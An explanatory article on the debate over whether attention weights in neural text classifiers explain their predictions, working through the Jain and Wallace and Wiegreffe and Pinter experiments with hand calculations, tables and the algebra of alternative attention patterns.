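# Whether attention weights explain a model's predictions when several attention patterns fit the same prediction

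## What attention weights are and why they are read as explanations

An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that combines the network's internal representations of many inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by taking a weighted average of them. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network computes a new set for every input. Because each weight belongs to a position in the input, researchers can easily colour a sentence by its weights, and they have long presented such pictures, called attention maps, as explanations of a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this practice, reporting that very different weights often give almost the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one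 defines the term, and the debate has continued since.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose a network has to output the probability that the review "A dull film" is positive. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, here three) and looks up a vector of numbers for each. An encoder turns these vectors into one hidden state per token, hₜ, which holds whatever the network has computed about position t. A scoring function then compares each hidden state with another vector, the query Q, and returns one number per token, sₜ. The query represents the question in question answering, but it can be a set of learned parameters in a classifier.

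The softmax function turns the scores into weights aₜ, the network adds up the weighted hidden states, and an output layer computes the prediction ŷ from that sum:

aₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ aₜhₜ)

Here θ stands for the learned parameters of the output layer, and σ squashes any number into a probability.

Two scoring functions are common. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced additive attention, in which a small neural network with learned parameters v, W₁ and W₂ does the comparing:

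sₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used the scaled dot product, where m is the number of components in each vector:

sₜ = (hₜ · Q) / √m

If the components of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance m, and dividing by √m brings the variance back to 1. Without the division, vectors with many components would produce scores that lie far apart. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients used in training would almost vanish. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both functions and got broadly comparable results.

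An example small enough to work out by hand uses the scaled dot product with m = 4, Q = (2, 0, 2, 0) and made-up hidden states.

| Token | hₜ | hₜ · Q | Score sₜ | exp(sₜ) | Weight aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| dull | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| film | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |

The weighted sum is (0.910, 0.335, 0.665, 0). With θ = (−1, 1, −2, −3), the output layer outputs about −1.91, which σ turns into a probability of 0.13 that the review is positive.

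One can also compute the sum token by token, since θ · Σ aₜhₜ equals Σ aₜ(θ · hₜ). The output layer's dot product θ · hₜ is 1 for "A", −3 for "dull" and 0 for "film", so "film" has a quarter of the attention but adds nothing to the total. Even in this simple case, a token's contribution depends on θ · hₜ as well as its attention weight.

### How the weights came to count as explanations

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because they look like shares of responsibility for a prediction. Everything the output layer receives has passed through the weighted average of the hidden states, and a hidden state with weight zero contributes nothing to that average. The weights also require no extra computation to obtain, and, as *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) points out, they have been trained for the task the model performs.

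Researchers first read attention weights as explanations in machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid of English words against French ones and took bright cells to mark the source words that mattered more for each output word. When their model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright cells followed the English phrase in reverse order, as a bilingual reader would expect. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the method to image captions. They wrote that visualising attention added "an extra layer of interpretability" and used the maps to get an intuition for why the model had captioned some images wrongly. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could have the "side benefit" of making models more interpretable.

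Jain and Wallace illustrate the common view that attention is "an important way to explain the workings of neural models" with a quotation from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). In the original sentence, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky make this claim at least for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarisation. The qualification matters because Jain and Wallace tested text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, but not translation.

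Jain and Wallace's other examples of interpretability claims are *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), which offers a replacement for softmax that can give some inputs a weight of exactly zero; *An Interpretable Knowledge Transfer Model for Knowledge Base Completion* (2017), which presents a sparse representation for filling gaps in databases of facts; and *RETAIN* (2016), in which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues predicted heart failure from patients' past visits. Choi and colleagues were already wary. They observed that the recurrence in a standard attention model "hinders interpretation", and that a visit's weight alone shows which visit was influential "but not why". They therefore kept each visit's vector a linear function of that visit's medical codes, and scored each code by multiplying the attention weight by the output layer's value for that code, the same product as in the hand calculation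 above. Jain and Wallace admit in a footnote that one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability.

### Three claims in one picture

A reader can interpret a heatmap over "A dull film" in three ways, and much of the later argument depends on which interpretation is meant.

The most modest reading is that the hidden state at "dull" had a weight of 0.665 in the average. This reading cannot be wrong because it only reports the arithmetic.

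A stronger claim is that the prediction depended mostly on the word "dull". People usually want this kind of claim from an explanation, but it does not follow from the weights, because the encoder may have mixed the words before attention averages them. Suppose the encoder copies some information from "dull" into the hidden state at "film", making it (1, 1, 0, 1). The query has a zero in the fourth place, so all three weights stay the same. But the output layer now scores "film" at −3 as well, and the probability falls from 0.13 to 0.07. The quarter of the weight on "film" now carries information from "dull". Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give a similar example, in which the vector at "movie" may be only 80% "movie", with the rest from "the" and "good".

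The remaining claim, which is about the world, is that "dull" is the part of the text that really indicates a bad review. A model can depend on a word that doesn't indicate this. Li and colleagues found that their sentiment model did better on the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" after they erased "skip". An accurate account of what that model depends on would highlight "skip", but it would be a poor guide to the review. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) study tasks where only a small, unknown segment of the input determines the right output, and show that training can produce models that are accurate but not interpretable.

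Authors easily move from one of these claims to another. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the weights as "a direct indication" of what is most important to the model, but shortly afterward urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this explanation plausible, but it would be faithful if the system did base its forecasts on that belief. In that case, the system's designers would badly need to know.

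The opposite case, a heatmap that is plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heatmap highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better with these maps because a sensible-looking one signals a correct answer, but the maps don't show how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think this kind of explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

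The distinction changes what we can conclude from an early test of attention as explanation. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a model to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. For 100 predicted codes, they showed a physician snippets of the note chosen by four methods, without saying which method chose each snippet.

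| How the snippet was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did well here, but so did the word-overlap method, which doesn't use the attention model and did equally well. With one physician and 100 codes, the small gaps between the top two rows mean little. The ratings are evidence of plausibility, meaning that attention picks out text a doctor finds sensible, but they don't show whether the model relied on that text.

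### Measuring dependence and difference

Testing for faithfulness requires some other estimate of what a prediction depended on. Two simple estimates recur in the debate. Both are forms of feature attribution, the general name for methods that score each input's contribution. Leave-one-out importance measures how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. Gradient importance measures how quickly the output changes when a word's entry in the input changes slightly. Jain and Wallace compute the gradient with the attention weights held fixed and ignore its sign. They do not regard either estimate as the ground truth.

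Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far a prediction moves. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two predicted distributions. In the original version of the example, where the encoder doesn't mix information between words, swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" by hand raises the probability of a positive review from 0.13 to 0.34 and lowers that of a negative one from 0.87 to 0.66, so the TVD is ½(0.21 + 0.21) = 0.21. In the version with the mixed hidden state, the same swap gives a TVD of 0 because the output layer assigns −3 to both words.

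Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. For distributions a and b with midpoint c = (a + b)/2,

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/cᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ bᵢ ln(bᵢ/cᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two attention distributions ranges from 0, when they are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they put weight on entirely different tokens. Swapping the weights of two tokens, 0.665 and 0.245, gives a JSD of 0.10. A high JSD and a total variation distance (TVD) near 0 mean that the attention weights have changed a lot but the prediction has barely changed.

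Kendall rank correlation (τ) compares two rankings of the same words. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the mixed example, deleting "dull" also removes what the encoder had copied from it, and the prediction changes by 0.50. Deleting "A" changes it by 0.02 and deleting "film" by 0.01. Ranking the words by these leave-one-out changes gives dull, A, film, while ranking them by attention gives dull, film, A. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

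That figure looks low even though the two rankings agree on the only word that matters. Kendall's measure counts the trivial difference between "A" and "film" as much as the large one between "dull" and the rest, and most words in a long document are trivial. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower their correlations in this way.

### One attention layer or many

The models at the centre of the 2019 exchange have a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another and carries a state forward from each to the next. The network is usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the text once from each end and joins the two states at every position. Bahdanau and colleagues used a closely related network so that each hidden state would hold information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby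 words. This mixing helps translation, but it also makes a weight hard to trace back to a word. Even so, a classifier of this kind produces one weight per token and one attention map per prediction.

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced and today's large language models use, combines information across tokens with attention instead of recurrence. Three learned projections turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network scores each token's query against the keys of all the tokens, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to average the values into a new vector for that token. One such computation is called a head. The encoder of the original translation model has six layers with eight parallel heads each, so a ten-token sentence produces 48 grids of 100 weights, or 4,800 weights in all, compared with ten in the recurrent classifier.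 Researchers therefore have to choose which of these grids to show or how to combine them, a problem they don't face with the recurrent models. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so some information bypasses the attention weights.

Most of the early evidence comes from the simpler design. Bibal and colleagues list work on the dispute up to 2022. Of the 22 entries that name a model architecture, nine include a transformer.

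## The case against: different attention, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace drew two requirements from the stronger reading of a heatmap, on which the highlighted words are responsible for the output. First, attention weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, such as gradients. Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction; if they don't, they are as plausible an explanation as the real ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the first requirement consistency and the second exclusivity, meaning that a prediction should have only one explanation, or a few closely related ones.

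Both requirements concern faithfulness, so evidence that people find attention maps sensible, such as the physician's ratings of hospital notes, doesn't show whether attention meets them. In the talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recall Jain's later admission that the paper assumed that any explanation must be faithful but didn't make this assumption clear enough.

### Tasks and encoders

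Most of the tasks require choosing between two labels. The scores in the table are F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) for classification and inference, and accuracy for question answering.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in tokens | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | Is a sentence positive or negative? | 19 | 0.81 |
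| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 179 | 0.88 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | Does a tweet mention an adverse drug reaction? | 20 | 0.61 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Is a post about baseball or hockey? | 115 | 0.94 |
| AG News | Is an article world news or business news? | 36 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Does a hospital discharge note carry the code for diabetes? | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Is a patient's anemia acute or chronic? | 2,188 | 0.92 |
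| CNN | Which person or thing in an article fills a gap in a sentence? | 761 | 0.64 |
| bAbI (three tasks) | What is the answer to a question about a simple story? | 8, 67, 421 | 1.0, 0.48, 0.62 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another, or neither? | 14 | 0.78 |

The main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, which mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state. After the conference and an online exchange with Wiegreffe and Pinter, Jain and Wallace released a revised version that also covers simpler encoders. One is a convolutional network whose filters span one, three, five or seven words. The other, which they call "average", passes each word's vector through a single learned projection, sets negative values to zero, and leaves all the combining to the attention layer. With this encoder, the hidden state at "dull" depends only on that word, so a weight on a position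 is a weight on a word. If attention disagreed with gradients as much here as with the LSTM, the encoder's mixing could not be the reason.

### Attention against gradients and deletion

For each test document, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention, by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance. They used Kendall's τ to compare the attention ranking with each of the other two, and averaged the results over the documents in each class.

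On IMDB, the average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with the averaging one. The two rankings agreed on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs with the recurrent encoder and more than four fifths with the averaging one, while unrelated rankings would agree on half. On 20 Newsgroups, the recurrent encoder's correlations were only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes, barely better than chance. Attention agreed no better with the effects of deleting each word (leave-one-out). In an earlier version of the paper, the recurrent encoder's average correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 with gradients and from 0.08 to 0.49 with leave-one-out.

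The gap between the encoders has a partly mechanical cause. Because the gradient calculation holds the attention weights fixed, the importance of word t is proportional to

| Σₛ aₛ θ · (∂hₛ/∂xₜ) |

where xₜ is the entry for word t in the input and the sum runs over all positions s. In the averaging encoder xₜ affects only hₜ, so the sum shrinks to a single term with aₜ as a factor. A word with twice the attention then has twice the gradient, other things being equal, and some correlation is guaranteed by the arithmetic. In the recurrent encoder xₜ can affect every hidden state, and the gradient blends the weights of all the positions that the word has reached. The value of 0.65 is therefore a generous standard to hold the recurrent model to. The comparison does locate the problem, though: much of the disagreement arises because the weights belong to hidden states and the gradients belong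 to words.

Statistical significance depends on the length of a text as well as on how strongly attention correlates with gradients. In the earlier version, the correlation was significant for 98 to 99% of IMDB reviews but only 42 to 52% of SST sentences, although the average correlations were similar (0.34 to 0.36 for IMDB and 0.31 to 0.37 for SST). The texts differ mainly in length. Two unrelated rankings of 19 words will often correlate at up to about 0.33 by chance, while for 179 words the limit is about 0.10. A significant result for a long document therefore shows that attention and gradients are related, but the relation can still be weak.

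Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words may depress Kendall's τ, and later work suggests that the effect is large. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) call the measure misleading because the order of the lowest-ranked words adds so much noise. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves and so depends mostly on the few words with large values. Their own LSTM models, trained on much the same datasets, gave average correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. The most damaging figures in the original test may therefore reflect the ranking of trivial words more than any disagreement about the important ones. But even with Pearson correlation, the same models reached only 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 on judging whether two questions are paraphrases.

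In their other concession, Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or deletion as the truth about a model. If attention and gradients disagree, the gradients could be wrong. But these two measures work quite differently and yet, as Wiegreffe and Pinter note, correlate well with each other, which strengthens Jain and Wallace's case. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this half of the paper convincing and criticized the experiments on alternative weights instead.

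### Shuffling the weights

In the simpler of those experiments, Jain and Wallace ran the trained model on a document, kept its hidden states, and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the word positions. They then computed the new prediction and measured its total variation distance (TVD) from the original. They repeated this 100 times and took the median distance.

In many documents where one word had a large attention weight, shuffling the weights produced only a small median change in the output. In one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. If the heavily weighted word were responsible for the output, shuffling should usually have changed the output a lot, since the large weight would almost certainly have moved to another word. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) later repeated the test in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They again found small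 changes for tasks with a single input text, but much larger changes for translation and tasks that relate two texts.

In the diabetes task, however, shuffling the weights changed the recurrent model's output a great deal when it predicted that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words, such as "diabetic", are almost enough to determine this prediction, so the predicted probability drops once the model stops attending to them. They regard this case as an exception, but it is useful because it shows that the test can detect when a prediction depends on attention.

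As many as 49 of the 100 shuffles could overturn a prediction without changing the median, so a small median means that a typical shuffle has little effect, but some shuffles may still have a large one.

### Searching for the most distant alternative

Shuffling keeps the same set of weights and only moves them around. Jain and Wallace also searched directly for weights that look as different as possible from the model's own while leaving the prediction almost where it was. They call the results adversarial attention. Writing a for the model's weights and b⁽¹⁾, …, b⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k alternatives, the search tries to maximise

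f = Σᵢ JSD(b⁽ⁱ⁾, a) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(b⁽ⁱ⁾, b⁽ʲ⁾)

on the condition that, for every i,

TVD(ŷ(b⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(a)) ≤ ε

The first sum, of Jensen-Shannon divergences (JSD), pushes each alternative away from the original weights. The second pushes the alternatives away from one another, so that the search does not return the same pattern k times. Two predictions count as the same if the TVD between them is at most ε, which is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small shifts across many possible answers can add up to a larger distance. With two classes, the TVD is the change in the predicted probability, so a review that the model scored at 0.60 has to stay between 0.59 and 0.61.

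A hard limit is awkward for the gradient-based optimiser that does the searching, so the search replaces it with a penalty and maximises

f − (λ/k) · Σᵢ max(0, TVD(ŷ(b⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(a)) − ε)

with λ = 500. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but in a quantity to be maximised this would reward breaking the limit.) An alternative that stays within ε costs nothing. With k = 1 there are no pairs of alternatives to compare, and overstepping the limit by 0.01 costs 5 points, while the most that any alternative can gain from its distance is 0.69. For each document, Jain and Wallace then report the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

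Their leading example is the negative film review from the shuffling test, which calls the film "a waste of time". The model's own weights emphasise "waste", and it predicts a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. The search moves the emphasis to "was", and the output is still 0.01. A reader would conclude from the first heatmap that the model had recognised an insult, but would have no idea from the second what it had recognised. Jain and Wallace hold that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible". Critics dispute this premise, arguing that several explanations may be valid.

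On many datasets, a large share of documents had alternative attention weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69, meaning the new weights fell almost entirely on words that had originally received little weight. The alternatives tended to differ less when the model concentrated its attention on one word, but this trend was weak, and every dataset contained documents where a high weight coexisted with a very different alternative. The diabetes task was again the exception, with low divergences for positive cases and high ones for negative cases.

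The distance between two sets of attention weights can also overstate how differently they explain a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the alternatives shown for question answering put the weight on another occurrence of the correct word. In a bAbI example, the text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. Because JSD compares positions, moving the weight from one "garden" to the other counts as a complete change of attention, but anyone reading either heatmap would conclude that the answer is "garden".

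### Why the alternatives exist

A little algebra shows that alternatives of this kind have to exist. As in the hand calculation for "A dull film", the output score of a two-class model is the attention-weighted sum of the token scores θ · hₜ, a form that Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, also use. With uₜ short for θ · hₜ, the sum is

z = Σₜ aₜuₜ

After the encoder runs, the token scores contain everything in the text that affects the prediction, and attention only sets the weights for averaging them.

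Let T be the number of tokens, and suppose we change the weights from a to a + d. To leave the prediction exactly as it was, the changes must satisfy two linear equations:

Σₜ dₜ = 0 (the weights still sum to 1)

Σₜ dₜuₜ = 0 (the output score stays the same)

Each equation removes one dimension from the T available, so T − 2 remain free. An IMDB review of average length leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move without affecting the output, and a diabetes note leaves 1,856. (If all the token scores are equal, the second equation adds nothing to the first, and any weights whatever give the same result.)

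The weights must also stay non-negative, which the equations do not ensure. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this in a proof about transformer attention heads. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps every weight positive, and the step can be extended until the first weight reaches zero. In the paper, the number of free dimensions is at least T minus the length of a head's output vector, minus 1. For a classifier with a single output score, that length is 1.

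Three tokens are enough to see this happen. Let their scores be 2, 2 and 0.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output score z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score uₜ | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| First set of weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.8 |
| Second set of weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 1.6 + 0 = 1.8 |

Both sets of weights give a probability of 0.86. The first heatmap highlights token 1 and the second highlights token 2, and the JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.31. With T = 3, the only way to change the weights without changing the prediction is to shift weight between tokens 1 and 2, leaving token 3 fixed. Moving all of token 1's weight to token 2 gives the weights (0, 0.9, 0.1), which have a JSD of 0.46 from the first set.

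Counting dimensions guarantees that alternatives exist, but not that they look very different. If the token scores change to 2.25, 0 and 0 and the weights stay at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the output score is again 1.8 and there is still one free direction. But the weight on token 1 now has to stay at 0.8, because the other tokens contribute nothing to the output score. Only the split of the remaining 0.2 between the other two tokens can change, and the most distant alternative has a divergence of only 0.04. This is a plausible model of the positive diabetes cases, where "diabetic" has a high score and hardly any other word does. In a negative case, the note contains no such word, the scores are presumably all similar, and the weights can take almost any values without changing the prediction much.

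The search allows more attention patterns than the exact equations do, because it lets the output move by up to ε, and σ is nearly flat at its extremes. At a probability of 0.50, the output score is 0, and an ε of 0.01 lets it move by only 0.04 in either direction. At a probability of 0.01, the score is about −4.6, and the same ε allows any score below about −3.9, since all such scores give probabilities between 0 and 0.02. For predictions this confident, such as the one for the "waste" review, the search only has to keep the score low enough.

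More output classes put more constraints on the attention weights. A softmax over C classes depends on C − 1 differences between output scores, which leaves T − C free dimensions for the weights over T tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find it unsurprising that many alternative weights exist in binary tasks, where a model reduces an average of 179 tokens to one number. They note that shuffling the weights without changing the prediction was hard on the CNN questions, the most open-ended of the tasks.

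Tokens can have similar scores because the text contains several clues. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, give the example of a favourable review with several passages, where high attention to any one of them would be enough for the verdict. But "was" in the film review is not a clue, and its score can be similar to that of "waste" for another reason. It comes before "waste", and the half of the LSTM that reads from right to left can carry the insult back to it, just as the encoder in the earlier example copied information from "dull" to "film". The algebra is the same in both cases. If token 2 in the table is a second compliment, the alternative heatmap shows other evidence that the model could have used, but if token 2 is a neutral word holding a copy of the first compliment, the heatmap highlights a word that contributed nothing of its own.

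Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar recurrent encoders make the hidden states at different positions in a text. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text, so it is 1 when they all point the same way. For ordinary LSTM encoders, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for randomly oriented vectors in the same space. When hidden states are similar, their weighted average changes little whatever the weights, which would explain why even randomly shuffling the weights so often had little effect on predictions. The similarity is far from complete, though, since a cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Stronger evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment in which Mohankumar and colleagues trained the same kind of model with a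 penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Across their datasets, shuffling the attention weights of the retrained models changed the predictions significantly.

In the model, a scoring function computes the attention weights, using the same learned parameters for every token of every text. The argument so far instead treats the weights as numbers that one can set by hand. Making the attention layer shift its emphasis from "waste" to "was" would require changing those parameters, which would also change the weights on other reviews. Jain and Wallace concede that the weights they found may be unlikely under the parameters the model learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider this a central flaw, because weights found separately for each document do not come from any trained model.

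## The case for: attention carries information that rivals lack

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, but object that Jain and Wallace's alternatives do not come from any trained model. Training adjusts the scoring function, the encoder and the output layer together, so each comes to depend on the others. In their view, setting the weights by hand removes the main reason for treating attention as an explanation, which is that the model learned to put its weight on those words.

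*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), written in parallel, contains the same objection, that nobody would rely on the substitute weights as an explanation because the model never produces them. Bibal and colleagues quote a blunter version from Ju and colleagues (2021), who think that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

The objection works well against the claim that "was" explains the "waste of time" review as well as "waste" does, because no known model would display that heatmap. It works less well against the simpler finding that the output hardly changed when the weights did. That finding is about the trained output layer and the hidden states, regardless of where the new weights came from. Jain and Wiegreffe recall Jain's reply to the objection in their 2023 talk. Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention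 model rather than a single heatmap, but asked why authors then show heatmaps for a handful of examples.

Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a new model for every comparison. In their conference slides, they say that if attention is a faithful explanation, the model should need attention to perform well, attention should be hard to manipulate, and its weights should still be useful outside the network that produced them. They ran four tests on Jain and Wallace's two-label tasks, leaving out the drug-reaction tweets because some were no longer available. The base model was the same bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, and its scores were within about 0.02 of the originals.

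### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a task needs attention by training the same network with the attention weights fixed to be equal within each text, so the output layer receives a plain average of the hidden states.

| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
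| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" dropped the two news tasks from its later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

If a plain average of the hidden states is enough to tell world news from business news in AG News, we should expect other weights to lead to the same answer. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's evidence, because the result is then weak evidence about tasks where attention matters. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use heatmaps on AG News. The model still produces weights for every article, and readers can't tell from the weights that the task could be done without them.

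The test also compares two separately trained models. An encoder trained with uniform weights can learn to compensate, for example by giving informative words larger hidden states. A small difference in F1 therefore shows that a model can do the task without attention, but it doesn't show that the original model doesn't use it.

### Variation between random seeds

The distance between two attention maps means little unless we know how far apart maps usually are. Jain and Wallace had no such baseline, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed from the base model only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. They then measured how far these models' attention diverged from the base model's on each test document.

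On SST, attention changed surprisingly little from seed to seed. On Diabetes, the results depended on the class. For notes without the diabetes code, models retrained with new seeds often distributed their attention quite differently from the base model, although they weren't trained to differ. For these same notes, Jain and Wallace's search had found alternatives very different from the base model's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider that finding less impressive because ordinary retraining also produces large differences.

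Variation between seeds can also count against attention as an explanation. If two models trained the same way but with different seeds highlight different words in the same hospital note, a doctor who sees only one of the heatmaps has good reason to doubt it. Each heatmap might still be faithful to its own model, since the two models may rely on different words (later work on pooling attention over several seeds starts from this kind of variation). But the seed test can't show whether they do. It provides a better baseline for judging an adversary, but by itself it supports neither side.

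### Guiding a simpler network

The strongest evidence for attention comes from lending the weights to another network. Wiegreffe and Pinter removed the LSTM and the attention layer and put in their place a single layer that processes each word on its own. With eₜ for the vector of word t, and W and b for learned parameters, the new network computes

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ aₜ tanh(Weₜ + b))

The weights aₜ come from outside the model and stay fixed during training and testing. A weight on a position is now a weight on the word at that position, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder.

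They compared four sources of weights: uniform weights, weights the word-level network learned itself, weights from the base LSTM, and weights from an adversary, an LSTM trained to imitate the base model's predictions with different attention. The top row of the table gives the F1 score for always answering "positive", calculated from the number of positive and negative test documents.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
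|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Always answering "positive") | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-level network scores higher with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or the weights it learned itself. The gain over uniform weights is largest on Diabetes, where the notes are very long and a plain average gives little weight to the few words that matter, and is only 0.012 on SST, where the sentences are short. With the LSTM's weights, the word-level network also scores higher than the full LSTM with uniform weights (0.905 against 0.879 on IMDB). Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that for these datasets the attention weights matter more than the architecture that processes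 the words.

On three of the datasets, the adversary's weights guide the network much less well than the learned weights do. On SST and IMDB they are worse than uniform weights, and on SST the network would have scored higher by always answering "positive". If the adversary's weights accounted equally well for which words matter, they should have guided the network equally well. This result clearly favours attention and is the basis for the claim that learned weights contain information their rivals lack.

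Anemia is the exception, because the adversary's weights guide the network as well as the originals do. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to most of the notes being positive and containing a handful of telling words that an adversary can't easily replace. As a result, the adversary's attention stayed closer to the base model's, at an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. This explanation seems incomplete, because the IMDB adversary's divergence was only 0.04 higher, at 0.615, yet its weights lowered the word-level network's F1 by 0.2. Perhaps the Anemia adversary kept some weight on the telling words and moved the rest, which the average divergence wouldn't show.

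### Training a rival model

The adversary is also Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own objection. A single set of learned parameters has to produce its attention for every document, so the alternative weights belong to a model that exists. With ŷ and a for the base model's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ′ and a′ for the adversary's, training minimises the following loss, summed over documents:

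L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ · KL(a′ ‖ a)

KL(a′ ‖ a) = Σₜ a′ₜ ln(a′ₜ/aₜ)

The first term is the total variation distance (TVD) between the two predictions, and it penalises the adversary for departing from the base model's output. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence rewards it for moving its attention away from the base model's. The parameter λ weights the KL term against TVD. At λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to imitate the base model's predictions. At λ = 0.001, one extra unit of KL offsets a change of 0.001 in the predicted probability.

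Such a small λ is enough because KL has no upper limit. If the base model gives a word a weight of 0.001 and the adversary gives it 0.9, that word alone adds 0.9 × ln 900, or about 6.1, to the KL. Wiegreffe and Pinter report their results in JSD, which has an upper limit.

They trained adversaries with many values of λ and, for each dataset, picked the one with the highest F1 among those whose average JSD from the base model was above 0.4. (For comparison, moving the main weight from one token to another in the earlier three-token example gave a JSD of 0.31.)

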